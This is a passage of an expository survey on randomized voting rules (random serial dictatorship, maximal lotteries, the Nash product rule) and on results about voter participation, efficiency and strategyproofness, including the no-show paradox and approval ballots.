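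The two computable schemes give very different results in the joint-abstention example. Each alternative is a favourite of two voters, so under the maximal recursive rule all four voters split their points evenly, and each alternative wins with probability 1/4. Under the other rule, second places break the tie. Alternatives a and b have two second places each and c and d have none, so voters 1 and 3 choose a, and voters 2 and 4 choose b.

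| Scheme | Lottery for the four ballots | Always ordinally efficient with ties? | Does voting strictly help? | Protection against lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | a, b: 1/3 each; c, d: 1/6 each | No | Yes, if improvement is possible | Strong |
| Maximal recursive rule | 1/4 each | No | Yes, if improvement is possible | Weak |
| Rank maximal equal contribution | a, b: 1/2 each | No | Yes, if improvement is possible | None in general |
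| Borda lottery | a, b: 1/2 each | Yes | Not always, but it never hurts | None in general |

The rank maximal rule is not always ordinally efficient, because voters don't coordinate their choices. But it is efficient whenever random serial dictatorship is, since every alternative that can win under the rank maximal rule can also win under random serial dictatorship. Aziz and colleagues checked every possible set of ballots with four voters and four alternatives and found no inefficient result. For larger groups, they generated random ballots with up to eight voters and eight alternatives, and at least 9,996 results in each batch of 10,000 were efficient. On this evidence, inefficient results are rare, though real ballots may differ from random ones.

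The drawback is that voters can gain by lying. Suppose voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d, e, voter 2 has the opposite ranking, and voter 3 ties c and d at the top and the rest below. Voter 3's share goes to d, because voter 2 ranks d second. If voter 1 moves c to second place and d to last, the share goes to c. Voter 1 prefers c to d, so she gains whatever her utilities are. When ballots contain no ties, the scheme coincides with the uniform random dictatorship, and voters can't gain from such lies.

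Very strong participation also conflicts with a fairness guarantee that seems reasonable, that every voter gets a lottery at least as good as an even draw from all alternatives. Aziz and colleagues show that no scheme can satisfy both. If one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, only the even draw meets the guarantee for both. This remains true if a third voter who ranks a, b, c joins, so the third voter gains nothing by voting.

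### A question from 2015

When voters rank alternatives without ties, random dictatorship is ordinally efficient and satisfies very strong participation. Brandl and colleagues asked whether any scheme has both properties when voters can express ties. Some schemes do for approval ballots, but the question is harder for weak preferences in general.

Each of the known candidates fails. Random serial dictatorship and the two computable schemes are sometimes inefficient, while the Borda lottery and a serial dictatorship with a fixed order can leave a voter without influence. Aziz also examined egalitarian simultaneous reservation, which extends eating at equal speed from objects to votes. It is ordinally efficient but fails even strong participation. In an example with six voters and eight alternatives, one voter raises the probability of her last choice from 1/9 to 1/6 by voting.

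A group can come as close to a solution as it likes by mixing two rules, for example by using the Borda lottery with probability 99% and random serial dictatorship with probability 1%. Brandl and colleagues showed that such a mixture is ex post efficient and satisfies very strong participation. For the four voters above, c and d now each win with probability only 1/600. The mixture still fails the ordinal test, because that test depends only on which alternatives can win. It also makes the guaranteed reward for voting a hundred times smaller. An exact solution would therefore have more theoretical than practical value, unless it also gave voters a substantial reward.

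Hofbauer still listed the question as open in 2019. The Technical University of Munich's list of papers on abstention by Brandt's group runs to 2025, and no title on it indicates an answer, though that is only weak evidence that nobody has found one. If such a scheme exists, it can't also be anonymous, neutral and weakly strategyproof, because those conditions already conflict with ordinal efficiency.

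### Honest rules and costly votes

If a rule treats a ballot that ranks all alternatives equally as an abstention, strategyproofness implies strong participation. Abstaining is then equivalent to reporting indifference, and voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences under a strategyproof rule. But strong participation only guarantees that voting never leaves a voter worse off than abstaining. When voting takes time or effort, strategyproof deterministic rules can still lead to extremely low turnout.

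In *Strategy-proofness implies minimal participation under single-peakedness*, Müller and Puppe (2023) imagine a faculty meeting that must divide a budget between research and teaching. Everyone has single-peaked preferences and knows the others' ideal points. Each person finds attending at least slightly inconvenient. The rule is deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof, and if everyone's ideal point moves in the same direction, the result must change. They prove that in any equilibrium with honest ballots, exactly one person votes, and that person has the lowest or the highest ideal point.

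Suppose three people want to spend 20%, 50% and 90% on research. The rule picks the middle ballot if the number of voters is odd, and the lower of the two middle ballots if it is even. If all three vote, the result is 50%. The person who wants 20% can leave without changing it, because the lower of 50% and 90% is also 50%. The person who wants 90% can then leave too. The person who wants 20% now has a reason to return, because the lower of 20% and 50% is 20%. Once she is back, the person who wants 50% has no influence and leaves. Only the person who wants 20% remains, and neither of the others can change the result by returning alone.

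The trouble comes from having to favour one side when the number of voters is even, and a lottery can avoid this. Müller (2022), in *Strategy-Proofness and Participation in Collective Decisions*, proposes a coin toss between the two middle ballots, which is still strategyproof. If the person who wants 20% leaves, the result changes from a certain 50% to a toss between 50% and 90%, which is worse for her. If the person who wants 90% leaves, the toss is between 20% and 50%, which is also worse for her. If the person who wants 50% leaves, she exchanges her ideal for a toss between 20% and 90%. All three therefore vote if their costs are low enough.

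Random dictatorship also gives everyone a reason to vote, but Müller objects that it rules out compromise. His scheme uses chance only when the number of voters is even. He proves that under the conditions above, no scheme that rewards everyone for voting can be deterministic for two consecutive numbers of voters, so his scheme randomizes about as rarely as possible. Averaging the ballots would give everyone influence without randomness, but voters would have a reason to exaggerate.

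These results describe small committees whose members know each other's views. In larger groups, voters are less certain about whether their ballots will matter.

### Turnout in practice

Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, argues that theorists should treat abstention as the norm. He cites turnouts of 52–62% in US presidential elections, 30–80% in Swiss referendums and 1–14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Even US company boards reach only 73%, and by one estimate more than 3% of their decisions would change if everyone voted. Low turnout is most harmful when voters differ from abstainers, as in participatory budgeting, where some age, ethnic and income groups vote far more than others.

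Meir considers the participation axiom at most a partial solution. In most models where voting has a cost, only a tiny fraction of a large population votes, even under rules where voting never leaves a voter worse off. Anthony Downs had already noted in 1957 that a single ballot is so unlikely to matter that even a small cost should outweigh its expected benefit, which makes it puzzling that so many people vote.

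Very strong participation guarantees each voter some influence, but not necessarily much. Suppose 1,000 other people vote on two options, and each is equally likely to support either. Under majority rule, with a coin toss for ties, one more ballot raises its option's chance of winning by about 1.3 percentage points. Under the uniform random dictatorship, the expected increase is only 0.05 points. If each of the others instead opposes the voter with probability 60%, her effect falls below one in ten billion under majority rule but is 0.06 points under random dictatorship. Random dictatorship thus protects the influence of people who expect to lose, although majority rule gives voters more influence when the result is close. If the voter in the minority valued getting her way at $1,000, her ballot would be worth 60 cents to her under random dictatorship, which may be less than the cost of travelling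 to vote.

A group can raise the value of a ballot by asking fewer people to vote. Meir discusses drawing a small sample of voters, so that each has enough influence to make voting worth the effort. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a majority vote among three randomly chosen people elects B about 35% of the time, and larger samples make this less likely. Random dictatorship is the extreme case, because the organizers could draw the name first and ask only that person. But Meir warns that people who know they won't be asked have little reason to inform themselves, so the public may become less engaged even if the sample represents it well.

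## From 2015: maximizing expected welfare removes the reason to abstain

Voting never leaves a voter worse off under the Borda lottery, because the lottery draws only from the alternatives with the highest total score. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, showed that the same holds for any rule that maximizes total welfare, under a very general definition of welfare. Their theorem leads to a randomized rule that elects Condorcet winners and still gives no group of voters a reason to abstain.

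### The proof for expected utility

Suppose each voter reports a utility for every alternative, and the rule picks a lottery with the highest total expected utility. Let p be the lottery when everyone votes and q the lottery when some group stays at home. Write G for the group's total expected utility and R for that of the remaining voters. Since p is best for everyone together and q is best for the remaining voters,

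G(p) + R(p) ≥ G(q) + R(q) and R(q) ≥ R(p).

Adding the two inequalities gives G(p) ≥ G(q), so the group's total welfare never falls when it joins. Brandl and colleagues call this property welfare participation. For a single voter, an honest ballot gives at least as much expected utility as abstaining. In a larger group, some members may lose if the others gain at least as much in total. The theorem covers only abstention, so voters may still have a reason to exaggerate their utilities.

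*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) notes that participation also holds if the rule always picks the best lottery from a fixed list instead of from all lotteries. This is true even if the list contains only one lottery, in which case the ballots have no effect.

### Utility for pairs of lotteries

Expected utility theory assumes independence, which means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and a third lottery to a coin toss between q and that third lottery. Maurice Allais described a violation in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, they are deciding whether to give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance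 of $5 million. The cases differ only in the remaining 89%, which brings $1 million in the first and nothing in the second, so independence requires the same decision in both.

In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that allows such choices. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries, which is positive if the person prefers p and negative if she prefers q. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). "Bilinear" means that the value for a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of the values for its parts, so the values for pairs of alternatives determine all the others:

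φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of alternatives x and y.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The strength of a preference for x over z is then the strength for x over y plus the strength for y over z. SSB utility drops this requirement. Suppose a person prefers $5 million to $1 million with strength 1, $1 million to nothing with strength 11, and $5 million to nothing with strength 13. These numbers produce both common answers to Allais's questions. If the 13 were 12, as expected utility requires, she would prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

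To measure welfare, one adds up the voters' SSB functions. A lottery p maximizes welfare if the total φ(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery always exists. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick an alternative and the total φ determines how much one pays the other. The lottery may have to mix several alternatives, because SSB preferences can be cyclic. For example, suppose voter 1 has ordinary utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and voter 2 prefers c to b, b to a, and c to a, each with strength 3. In total, b then beats a by 1, c beats b by 1, and a beats c by 1. No single alternative maximizes welfare, but a lottery that gives each of them probability 1/3 does.

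The proof for expected utility carries over almost unchanged. Write φ with a subscript N for all voters, G for the group and R for the rest. Since the total for all voters is the sum of the other two,

φ_G(p, q) = φ_N(p, q) + φ_R(q, p).

Both terms on the right are at least zero, because p maximizes welfare for all voters and q maximizes it for the rest.

### Does participation imply welfare maximization?

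Not in general, since a rule that ignores the ballots also satisfies welfare participation. But Brandl and colleagues proved a partial converse, which requires two further properties of the rule:

- Replacing every voter with the same number of copies doesn't change the lottery (homogeneity).
- If a single alternative is the only lottery that maximizes welfare, the rule elects it.

The set of possible preferences must also contain the exact opposite of every preference in it, and each alternative must be the unique best choice for some electorate with preferences from this set. Under these conditions, every rule that satisfies welfare participation maximizes welfare.

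To prove this, suppose the rule picks p for some electorate although the voters' total welfare favours an alternative x over p by an amount c. If we copy the electorate k times, the rule still picks p by homogeneity. Now let newcomers join, consisting of an exact opposite for each existing voter and a small group for whom x is the unique best choice. The opposites cancel out the existing voters, so the rule must elect x. But the opposites favour p over x by kc in total, while the small group favours x over p by a fixed amount d. If k is large enough, kc exceeds d and the newcomers as a whole would have done better to stay away, which contradicts welfare participation.

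The 2015 working paper also has a version that replaces the requirement that the rule elect a unique best alternative with two others: adding two voters with opposite preferences must never change the lottery, and each alternative must be certain to win for some electorate.

### Maximal lotteries

Rankings don't show the strength of a preference, so suppose that every preference has strength 1 and every tie has strength 0. Then φ(p, q) is the probability that p yields the better of two independent draws, minus the probability that q does. A voter with this SSB function therefore judges lotteries by pairwise comparison. The voters' values for x over y add up to the majority margin between x and y, so the lotteries that maximize welfare are exactly the maximal lotteries.

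*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. They can be found by linear programming, and a given set of ballots almost always has only one.

By the theorem, voting never lowers a group's total welfare, measured by pairwise comparison. The members of a group therefore can't all get a stochastically better lottery by abstaining. If they could, each would also prefer that lottery by pairwise comparison, so voting would lower the group's total.

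If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery elects it with certainty, because any other lottery has a negative expected margin against it. Moulin's theorem does not apply to maximal lotteries, since it covers only deterministic rules. By the partial converse, every homogeneous scheme that elects Condorcet winners and satisfies welfare participation by pairwise comparison must return maximal lotteries. Participation by stochastic dominance does not require maximal lotteries, even when it is extended to groups. For example, it is also satisfied by the scheme that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise draws evenly from all the alternatives.

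Maximal lotteries are efficient by pairwise comparison, because any lottery that was at least as good for everyone and better for someone would have higher total welfare. Maximal lotteries are also ordinally efficient, because a stochastically better lottery is always better by pairwise comparison.

Some writers use a variant of maximal lotteries that counts a majority of 51 to 49 the same as one of 100 to 0. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with 100 voters, of whom 49 rank c > a > b, 48 rank a > b > c, and 3 rank b > c > a. The variant elects b with probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The maximal lottery elects c with probability 0.94, b with probability 0.04, and a with probability 0.02.

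### Five voters in a cycle

Suppose two of five voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and one ranks c > a > b. Alternative a beats b by 3 votes to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2, so there is no Condorcet winner.

When three alternatives form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margin is 3 between b and c and 1 for the other pairs, so a is chosen with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Against b, for example, a wins by 1 and c loses by 3, so the lottery's expected margin is 3/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 3 = 0. It is also zero against a and c, so no lottery beats this one.

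If the fifth voter abstains, a ties with both b and c, and b beats c by 4 to 0. Any lottery that gives c a chance loses to b, but every mixture of a and b is maximal. Whether she gains by voting depends on which of these mixtures the scheme would pick without her.

| Lottery | Chance of her first choice, c | Chance of c or a |
|---|---|---|
| She votes: a 3/5, b 1/5, c 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| She abstains, and the scheme picks half a, half b | 0 | 1/2 |
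| She abstains, and the scheme picks a for certain | 0 | 1 |

If abstaining would give an even lottery between a and b, the lottery she gets by voting stochastically dominates it. If abstaining would give a for certain, neither lottery dominates. Voting then replaces a with c one time in five and with b one time in five, so it is neutral by pairwise comparison. By expected utility, she does better to abstain if she values a at more than halfway between b and c. A scheme that breaks the tie in favour of a therefore violates strong participation here, while one that mixes a and b evenly does not.

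The same ballots show how welfare participation applies to groups. Suppose one voter who ranks a, b, c and one who ranks b, c, a abstain. The remaining three voters form a symmetric cycle, and each alternative wins with probability 1/3. If the two vote, the probability of a rises to 3/5. By pairwise comparison, the first voter gains 4/15 and the second loses 4/15, so their total welfare stays the same.

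### Twelve voters are too many for strong participation

More careful tie-breaking can't always secure strong participation. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) proved that with at least four alternatives and 12 voters, no scheme that elects Condorcet winners satisfies strong participation. They found the argument with a SAT solver, a simpler relative of an SMT solver.

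Under strong participation, for every k, a voter who joins never lowers the total chance of her top k alternatives, and a voter who leaves never lowers the total chance of her bottom k. Suppose there are ten voters, and write abcd for the ranking a, b, c, d. Two voters have the ranking abdc, three have bdca, three have cabd and two have dcab. Suppose also that at least one of a and b has a positive chance of winning.

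1. Let two abcd voters join. Then a or b still has a chance.
2. Suppose a has a chance. Let two bdca voters leave and one acdb voter join. Those who leave rank a last and the newcomer ranks it first, so a keeps its chance. But c now beats every rival by 6 votes to 5 and must win for certain.
3. So among the twelve voters, b has a chance and a has none. Let both dcab voters leave, who rank b last, and then two cabd voters, who rank b and d at the bottom. Then b or d has a chance.
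4. If b has a chance, let a badc voter join. She ranks b first, so b keeps its chance, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
5. If d has a chance, let an abcd voter leave and three dcba voters join. Then d keeps its chance, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

Each possibility leads to a contradiction. If c or d has a chance of being chosen at the start instead, the same argument works after swapping a with d and b with c, because this swap leaves the original ten ballots unchanged. To extend the argument to more alternatives, one can add them at the bottom of every ballot.

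For four alternatives, 12 voters is the exact threshold, as it is for deterministic rules. For up to 11 voters, the solver found a deterministic rule that elects Condorcet winners and satisfies strong participation. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 patterns of majority margins. A small committee could use it, though its members might find it hard to understand why someone won.

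### Efficiency and a guaranteed reward

Under maximal lotteries, a voter doesn't always gain by turning up, because one ballot often can't displace a Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) proved in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that with at least four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme satisfies both efficiency and very strong participation, when both are judged by pairwise comparison. This holds even when ballots contain no ties.

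The proof begins with ten voters. Six put a first and rank b, c and d below it in all six possible orders. The other four rank b, a, c, d; b, a, d, c; c, a, b, d; and c, a, d, b. Everyone prefers a to d. Swapping b and c leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so a fair scheme must give b and c equal chances. If b, c or d has any chance, electing a for certain is at least as good for everyone and better for the six who put a first. An efficient scheme must therefore elect a.

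An eleventh voter joins, who ranks d, a, b, c. Voting must give her a result she prefers to a for certain, so d must become more likely to win than b and c together. Then a twelfth voter joins, who ranks d, a, c, b. The ballots are now symmetric between b, c and d. If these three had equal positive chances, every voter would prefer a for certain, so the scheme must again elect a. But before the twelfth voter joined, her favourite, d, was more likely to win than b and c together, so she would have done better not to vote.

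The conflict disappears with three alternatives. Brandt and colleagues construct a scheme that draws a ballot at random. If exactly one alternative is nobody's last choice, the scheme first deletes whichever of the other two has fewer first-place votes, or both if they are tied.

Pairwise comparison also makes honesty harder to achieve. With at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters (five or more), every scheme that elects Condorcet winners sometimes lets a voter benefit from lying, as judged by pairwise comparison. The same is true of every anonymous, neutral and efficient scheme with at least four alternatives and at least three voters, except possibly when there are four or six voters. By contrast, when efficiency is based on stochastic dominance and voters' rankings have no ties, the uniform random dictatorship is efficient and strategyproof and satisfies very strong participation.

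### Do people compare lotteries this way?

Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that people systematically violate independence and transitivity. This is a reason to consider SSB utility, but it doesn't show that people use pairwise comparison, which is only one kind of SSB utility. Pairwise comparison doesn't explain Allais's paradox. In his first question, the gamble has a 10% chance of giving a better result than the certain $1 million and a 1% chance of giving a worse one. In the second, the gamble on $5 million has a 10% chance of giving the better result and a 9.9% chance of giving the worse one. Someone using pairwise comparison would therefore choose the gamble on $5 million both times, but many people choose the certain million in the first question.

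One can interpret pairwise comparison as avoiding regret, since a voter picks the lottery that is less likely to leave her wishing she had the other. But Brandt and colleagues concede that it is hard for voters, who have to multiply probabilities. It can also produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst. She is indifferent between b for certain and an even draw between a and d. She is also indifferent between that draw and an even draw between b and c. Yet she prefers b for certain to the draw between b and c.

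The most serious objection is that pairwise comparison does not measure how much better one alternative is than another. In Zeckhauser's club, the musical is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery selects it with certainty, although only one member likes it best. By pairwise comparison, the other 100 members are indifferent between the musical and a coin toss between football and ballet, because the toss gives each of them something better half the time and something worse half the time. But if they value the musical at 0.1, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, the coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 for each of them. Maximal lotteries maximize welfare only if we assume that all preferences are equally strong, and they can produce much less welfare than another lottery once strength of preference is counted.

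The theorem implies that, under maximal lotteries, a voter never gets a stochastically better lottery by abstaining. Even someone who rejects pairwise comparison can accept this consequence.

### How often can voters gain by lying?

In the five-voter example, a voter who ranks b, c, a can gain by swapping b and c on her ballot. Stricker's *An Asymptotic Study of the Axiomatic Properties of Social Decision Schemes* shows that the maximal lottery then becomes an even draw among the three alternatives. Her chance of getting b rises from 1/5 to 1/3, even though she ranked it lower, and the chance of her last choice falls from 3/5 to 1/3, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

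Brandl and colleagues proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can gain by lying, even by pairwise comparison. If every alternative loses a majority vote to some other, and every possible ranking appears on some ballot, someone can always gain by lying.

They also simulated elections with three to six alternatives and up to 29 voters, testing every possible lie for 2,000 sets of ballots of each size. As the number of voters grew, the share of elections in which a voter could get a stochastically better lottery by lying quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner. For five alternatives and many voters, that share was about a quarter.

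These figures probably overstate the problem. The simulations treated all possible combinations of ballots as equally likely, ignoring who cast which, and such models produce too few Condorcet winners. A review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 concluded that elections without a Condorcet winner are probably not widespread.

In the simulations, maximal lotteries also rarely involved much randomness. With five alternatives and 501 voters, a single alternative was certain to win in about 75% of cases. With 21 alternatives, this fell to about 31%, but on average fewer than three alternatives had any chance of winning.

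Maximal lotteries are never ordinally inefficient, and Stricker's simulations suggest that random serial dictatorship rarely is. With four to nine alternatives and up to 11 voters, it produced an ordinally inefficient lottery in less than 1% of cases. The variant of maximal lotteries that ignores the size of majorities can also be ordinally inefficient, but Brandl and colleagues found no such cases in their simulations.

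## From 2005: approval ballots, where efficiency and turnout can be combined

Maximal lotteries treat all preferences as equally strong, which can be badly wrong when voters rank many alternatives. This assumption is less of a problem on approval ballots, where each voter divides the alternatives into those she approves and those she doesn't. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied lotteries based on such ballots in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005). If an approved alternative is worth 1 to a voter and any other is worth 0, her expected utility is the probability that an approved alternative wins.

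Several distinctions then disappear. One lottery stochastically dominates another for a voter exactly when it gives her at least as high a chance of an alternative she approves, so she can rank any two lotteries. The ordinal and cardinal tests coincide, and "efficient" below means that a lottery passes both. Weak strategyproofness is equivalent to the full version, and participation is equivalent to strong participation. Pairwise comparison also gives the same ranking of lotteries.

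Combining efficiency and turnout in this way relies on the assumption that a voter doesn't care which approved alternative wins. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) give the example of a club that divides its weekly meetings between time slots. The assumption fits well there because a member cares about how many meetings she can attend. They concede that it is less natural for dividing public money between a library and a concert hall.

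The ex post and ex ante tests can still disagree on approval ballots. Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, showed that this can happen whenever there are at least five voters and four alternatives, but never with fewer of either. In the smallest example, five voters approve {a, c}, {b, d}, {a, d}, {a} and {b, c}. Random serial dictatorship is ex ante inefficient in this example and in every other case where the two tests disagree on approval ballots.

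The tests differ in this example because of voter 4. Without her, each alternative has two supporters, and Echenique and colleagues point out that the tests give the same result whenever all alternatives have equally many supporters. The tests also give the same result if the alternatives can be ordered so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch, such as the hours from two to five.

### Electing the most approved alternative

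Bogomolnaia and colleagues began with the utilitarian rule, which is ordinary approval voting with ties for the most approvals broken by an even lottery. On these ballots, the Borda lottery gives the same result, and maximal lotteries also randomize over the most approved alternatives.

The rule is efficient because it maximizes total utility. It is also strategyproof, because a voter who misreports her approvals can only help alternatives she dislikes or hurt alternatives she likes.

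The utilitarian rule is also anonymous and neutral, so the impossibility theorem that Brandl and colleagues found by computer holds only when ballots can have more than two levels.

Its weakness is that it can give a minority nothing. In the example, a has three approvals and the others have two each, so a wins for certain, and voters 2 and 5 never get an alternative they approve of. Voter 2's ballot doesn't affect the result, because a still wins if she stays at home.

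### How much protection for minorities?

Bogomolnaia and colleagues asked for a modest guarantee that each of n voters gets an approved alternative with probability at least 1/n. Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof and meets this guarantee, since each voter comes first with probability 1/n, but it is inefficient. They proved that with at least five voters and 17 alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme combines the guarantee with efficiency and strategyproofness.

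Duddy objected that the guarantee permits unfair schemes because it doesn't depend on how many voters approve each option. If 99 voters approve only *a* and one approves only *b*, a scheme could give *b* a 99% chance and still satisfy the guarantee. His alternative, proportional sharing, requires that for any group of voters, the chance that at least one member approves the winner is at least the group's share of the electorate. In this example, *a* would need a 99% chance.

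Proportional sharing is compatible with anonymity, neutrality, efficiency and strategyproofness if and only if there are at most four voters or at most three alternatives. This result lowered the number of alternatives needed for an impossibility from 17 to four, but it uses a stronger fairness condition, since proportional sharing implies the 1/n guarantee when applied to a group of one voter.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues had conjectured that a far weaker condition already causes the conflict. Positive share requires only that every voter has some chance of an approved alternative, however small. They also did not know whether one could drop anonymity or neutrality. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, confirmed the conjecture without either:

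With at least six voters and four alternatives, no scheme is efficient, strategyproof and gives every voter a positive share.

If the scheme must be anonymous and neutral, five voters are enough. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in a later presentation with the same title, prove this with only two sets of ballots. One is the running example, and the other differs from it only in voter 2's ballot:

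| Voter | Honest ballots | After voter 2's lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| 2 | {a, b} | {b, d} |
| 3 | {a, d} | {a, d} |
| 4 | {a} | {a} |
| 5 | {b, c} | {b, c} |

In the honest column, swapping b and c leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so both must have the same chance of winning. Voter 5 approves only these two, so positive share requires that chance to be greater than zero. Voter 2 therefore sometimes gets c, which she doesn't approve.

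In the other column, swapping c and d leaves the ballots unchanged, so c and d must have the same chance of being chosen. If that chance were above zero, moving it to a and b would help voter 4 and hurt nobody. An efficient scheme must therefore choose between a and b. Voter 2 truly approves both, so she gains by lying, because she is now certain to get an outcome she approves.

### A proof through 386 sets of ballots

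Without anonymity and neutrality, the proof can't rely on symmetry and is far longer. The researchers found it with a SAT solver, which handles statements that are true or false but not probabilities. The solver can handle efficiency and positive share because they depend only on which alternatives can win. Strategyproofness depends on the exact probabilities, so the researchers replaced it with a weaker requirement that rules out only extreme lies, such as those that make a voter certain of an approved alternative when an honest ballot would not. Every strategyproof scheme meets this weaker requirement, so the theorem applies to strategyproof schemes too.

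The proof starts with six voters who approve {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Positive share requires that b and c both have a chance of winning. But a and d can't both have a chance, because moving equal amounts of probability from them to b and c would help the first two voters and hurt nobody.

Suppose it is d, and the third ballot changes from {a, b} to {a, b, c}. If the new ballot is honest, the voter could still submit {a, b} and be certain of an approved alternative. Her honest ballot must also guarantee her one, so d has no chance under the new ballots either. Neither does a, because everyone who approves a now also approves c, and c has other supporters, which leaves only b and c.

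The argument continues, changing one ballot at a time. After 191 sets of ballots, it returns to the first set and implies that d must have a chance after all. A second chain, through another 195 sets, rules out the remaining possibility.

This theorem also limits how far a scheme can encourage turnout. On approval ballots, very strong participation means that voting raises a voter's chance of getting an approved alternative unless she was already certain of one. Her chance after voting is therefore always positive, which is positive share. So with at least six voters and four alternatives, no scheme can satisfy efficiency, strategyproofness and very strong participation together. Any two of these are compatible. The utilitarian rule, for example, is efficient and strategyproof but lacks very strong participation.

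### Honesty and turnout without full efficiency

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, which Duddy introduced, each of n voters controls a probability of 1/n and splits it evenly among those of her approved alternatives that have the most approvals overall. On approval ballots, this rule is the same as rank maximal equal contribution. Voters can gain by lying under rank maximal equal contribution when they rank alternatives in more than two tiers, but the rule is strategyproof on approval ballots.

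In the running example, voters 1, 3 and 4 give their shares to a. Voter 2 splits hers between b and d, which have two approvals each, and voter 5 splits hers between b and c. The result is 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/10 each for c and d.

Aziz and colleagues showed that the rule satisfies very strong participation, as rank maximal equal contribution does in general. A voter who joins adds her own share to alternatives she approves, and her ballot never moves other voters' shares away from those alternatives.

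The conditional utilitarian rule is ex post efficient but not always ex ante efficient. In the running example, moving the chances of c and d to a and b would raise voter 4's chance from 60% to 70% without lowering anyone else's. Still, the rule never gives lower total utility than random serial dictatorship, and it is ex ante efficient whenever random serial dictatorship is. Suppose six voters approve {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, e}. The conditional utilitarian rule picks a or b with probability 1/2 each, so every voter's chance is 1/2. Random serial dictatorship gives a and b only 1/3 each and the others 1/9 each, so every voter's chance is 4/9.

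Aziz and colleagues also gave a formula that bounds the possible waste. No other lottery can raise everyone's chance by more than about 8% with five voters or 18% with ten. With 1,000 voters, no other lottery can multiply everyone's chance by more than about 3.7. Random serial dictatorship can be worse by a factor of more than 20 with that many voters, though the examples that show this need an enormous number of alternatives.

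If each voter approves an unbroken stretch of an ordered list, the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient as well, so all three goals are compatible. Members of a club might vote this way when choosing between meeting times.

### Efficiency and turnout without honesty

The Nash product rule picks the lottery that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. It is efficient, because any lottery that helped one voter and hurt none would have a higher product.

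In the running example, the rule gives a probability 3/5 and b probability 2/5. With c and d excluded, three voters have chance p(a) of an approved alternative and two have chance p(b), so the product is p(a)³p(b)², which is highest at these values. As an alternative gains probability, the logarithm of the product rises at a rate equal to the sum of 1/u over its supporters, where u is a supporter's chance of an approved alternative. This rate is 3 × 5/3 = 5 for a and 2 × 5/2 = 5 for b, but only 5/3 + 5/2, or about 4.2, for c and for d, so shifting probability to c or d would lower the product.

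Voter 4 gains by voting. Without her ballot, every lottery that gives a and b equal chances, and c and d equal chances, maximizes the product, so her chance of getting a is at most 1/2. Voting raises it to 3/5.

Aziz and colleagues proved that the rule always satisfies very strong participation. A voter never loses by joining. As with any rule that maximizes a sum over the voters, this follows from adding two inequalities, one for each lottery. To see that she gains, suppose first that, if she doesn't vote, the chance that an alternative she approves is chosen is zero. This chance must become positive when she votes, since the product would otherwise be zero.

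Now suppose her chance is u, between zero and one, and voting leaves it unchanged. The two inequalities then imply that the same lottery is best with and without her. This lottery gives some chance to an alternative x she approves and to an alternative y she doesn't. Because it is best for the others, moving a tiny amount of probability from y to x has practically no effect on the sum of their logarithms, but it raises her logarithm at the rate 1/u. The lottery therefore can't be best once she is included, which is a contradiction.

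For approval ballots, this answers the question Brandl and colleagues asked in 2015. An anonymous and neutral scheme can be ordinally efficient and still reward every voter for turning up. The Nash product rule does this, and so do other schemes, such as maximizing the sum of the square roots of the voters' utilities. In the example, that scheme assigns probability 9/13 to a and 4/13 to b. The function applied to each voter's utility must rise infinitely steeply at zero, so that ignoring a voter completely is never best.

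The Nash product rule stands out in this family for its fairness to groups. It is the only member that guarantees k voters with identical ballots a chance of at least k/n that an alternative they approve is chosen. It also satisfies average fair share, which requires that if everyone in a group approves the same alternative, the group's average utility is at least its share of the electorate.

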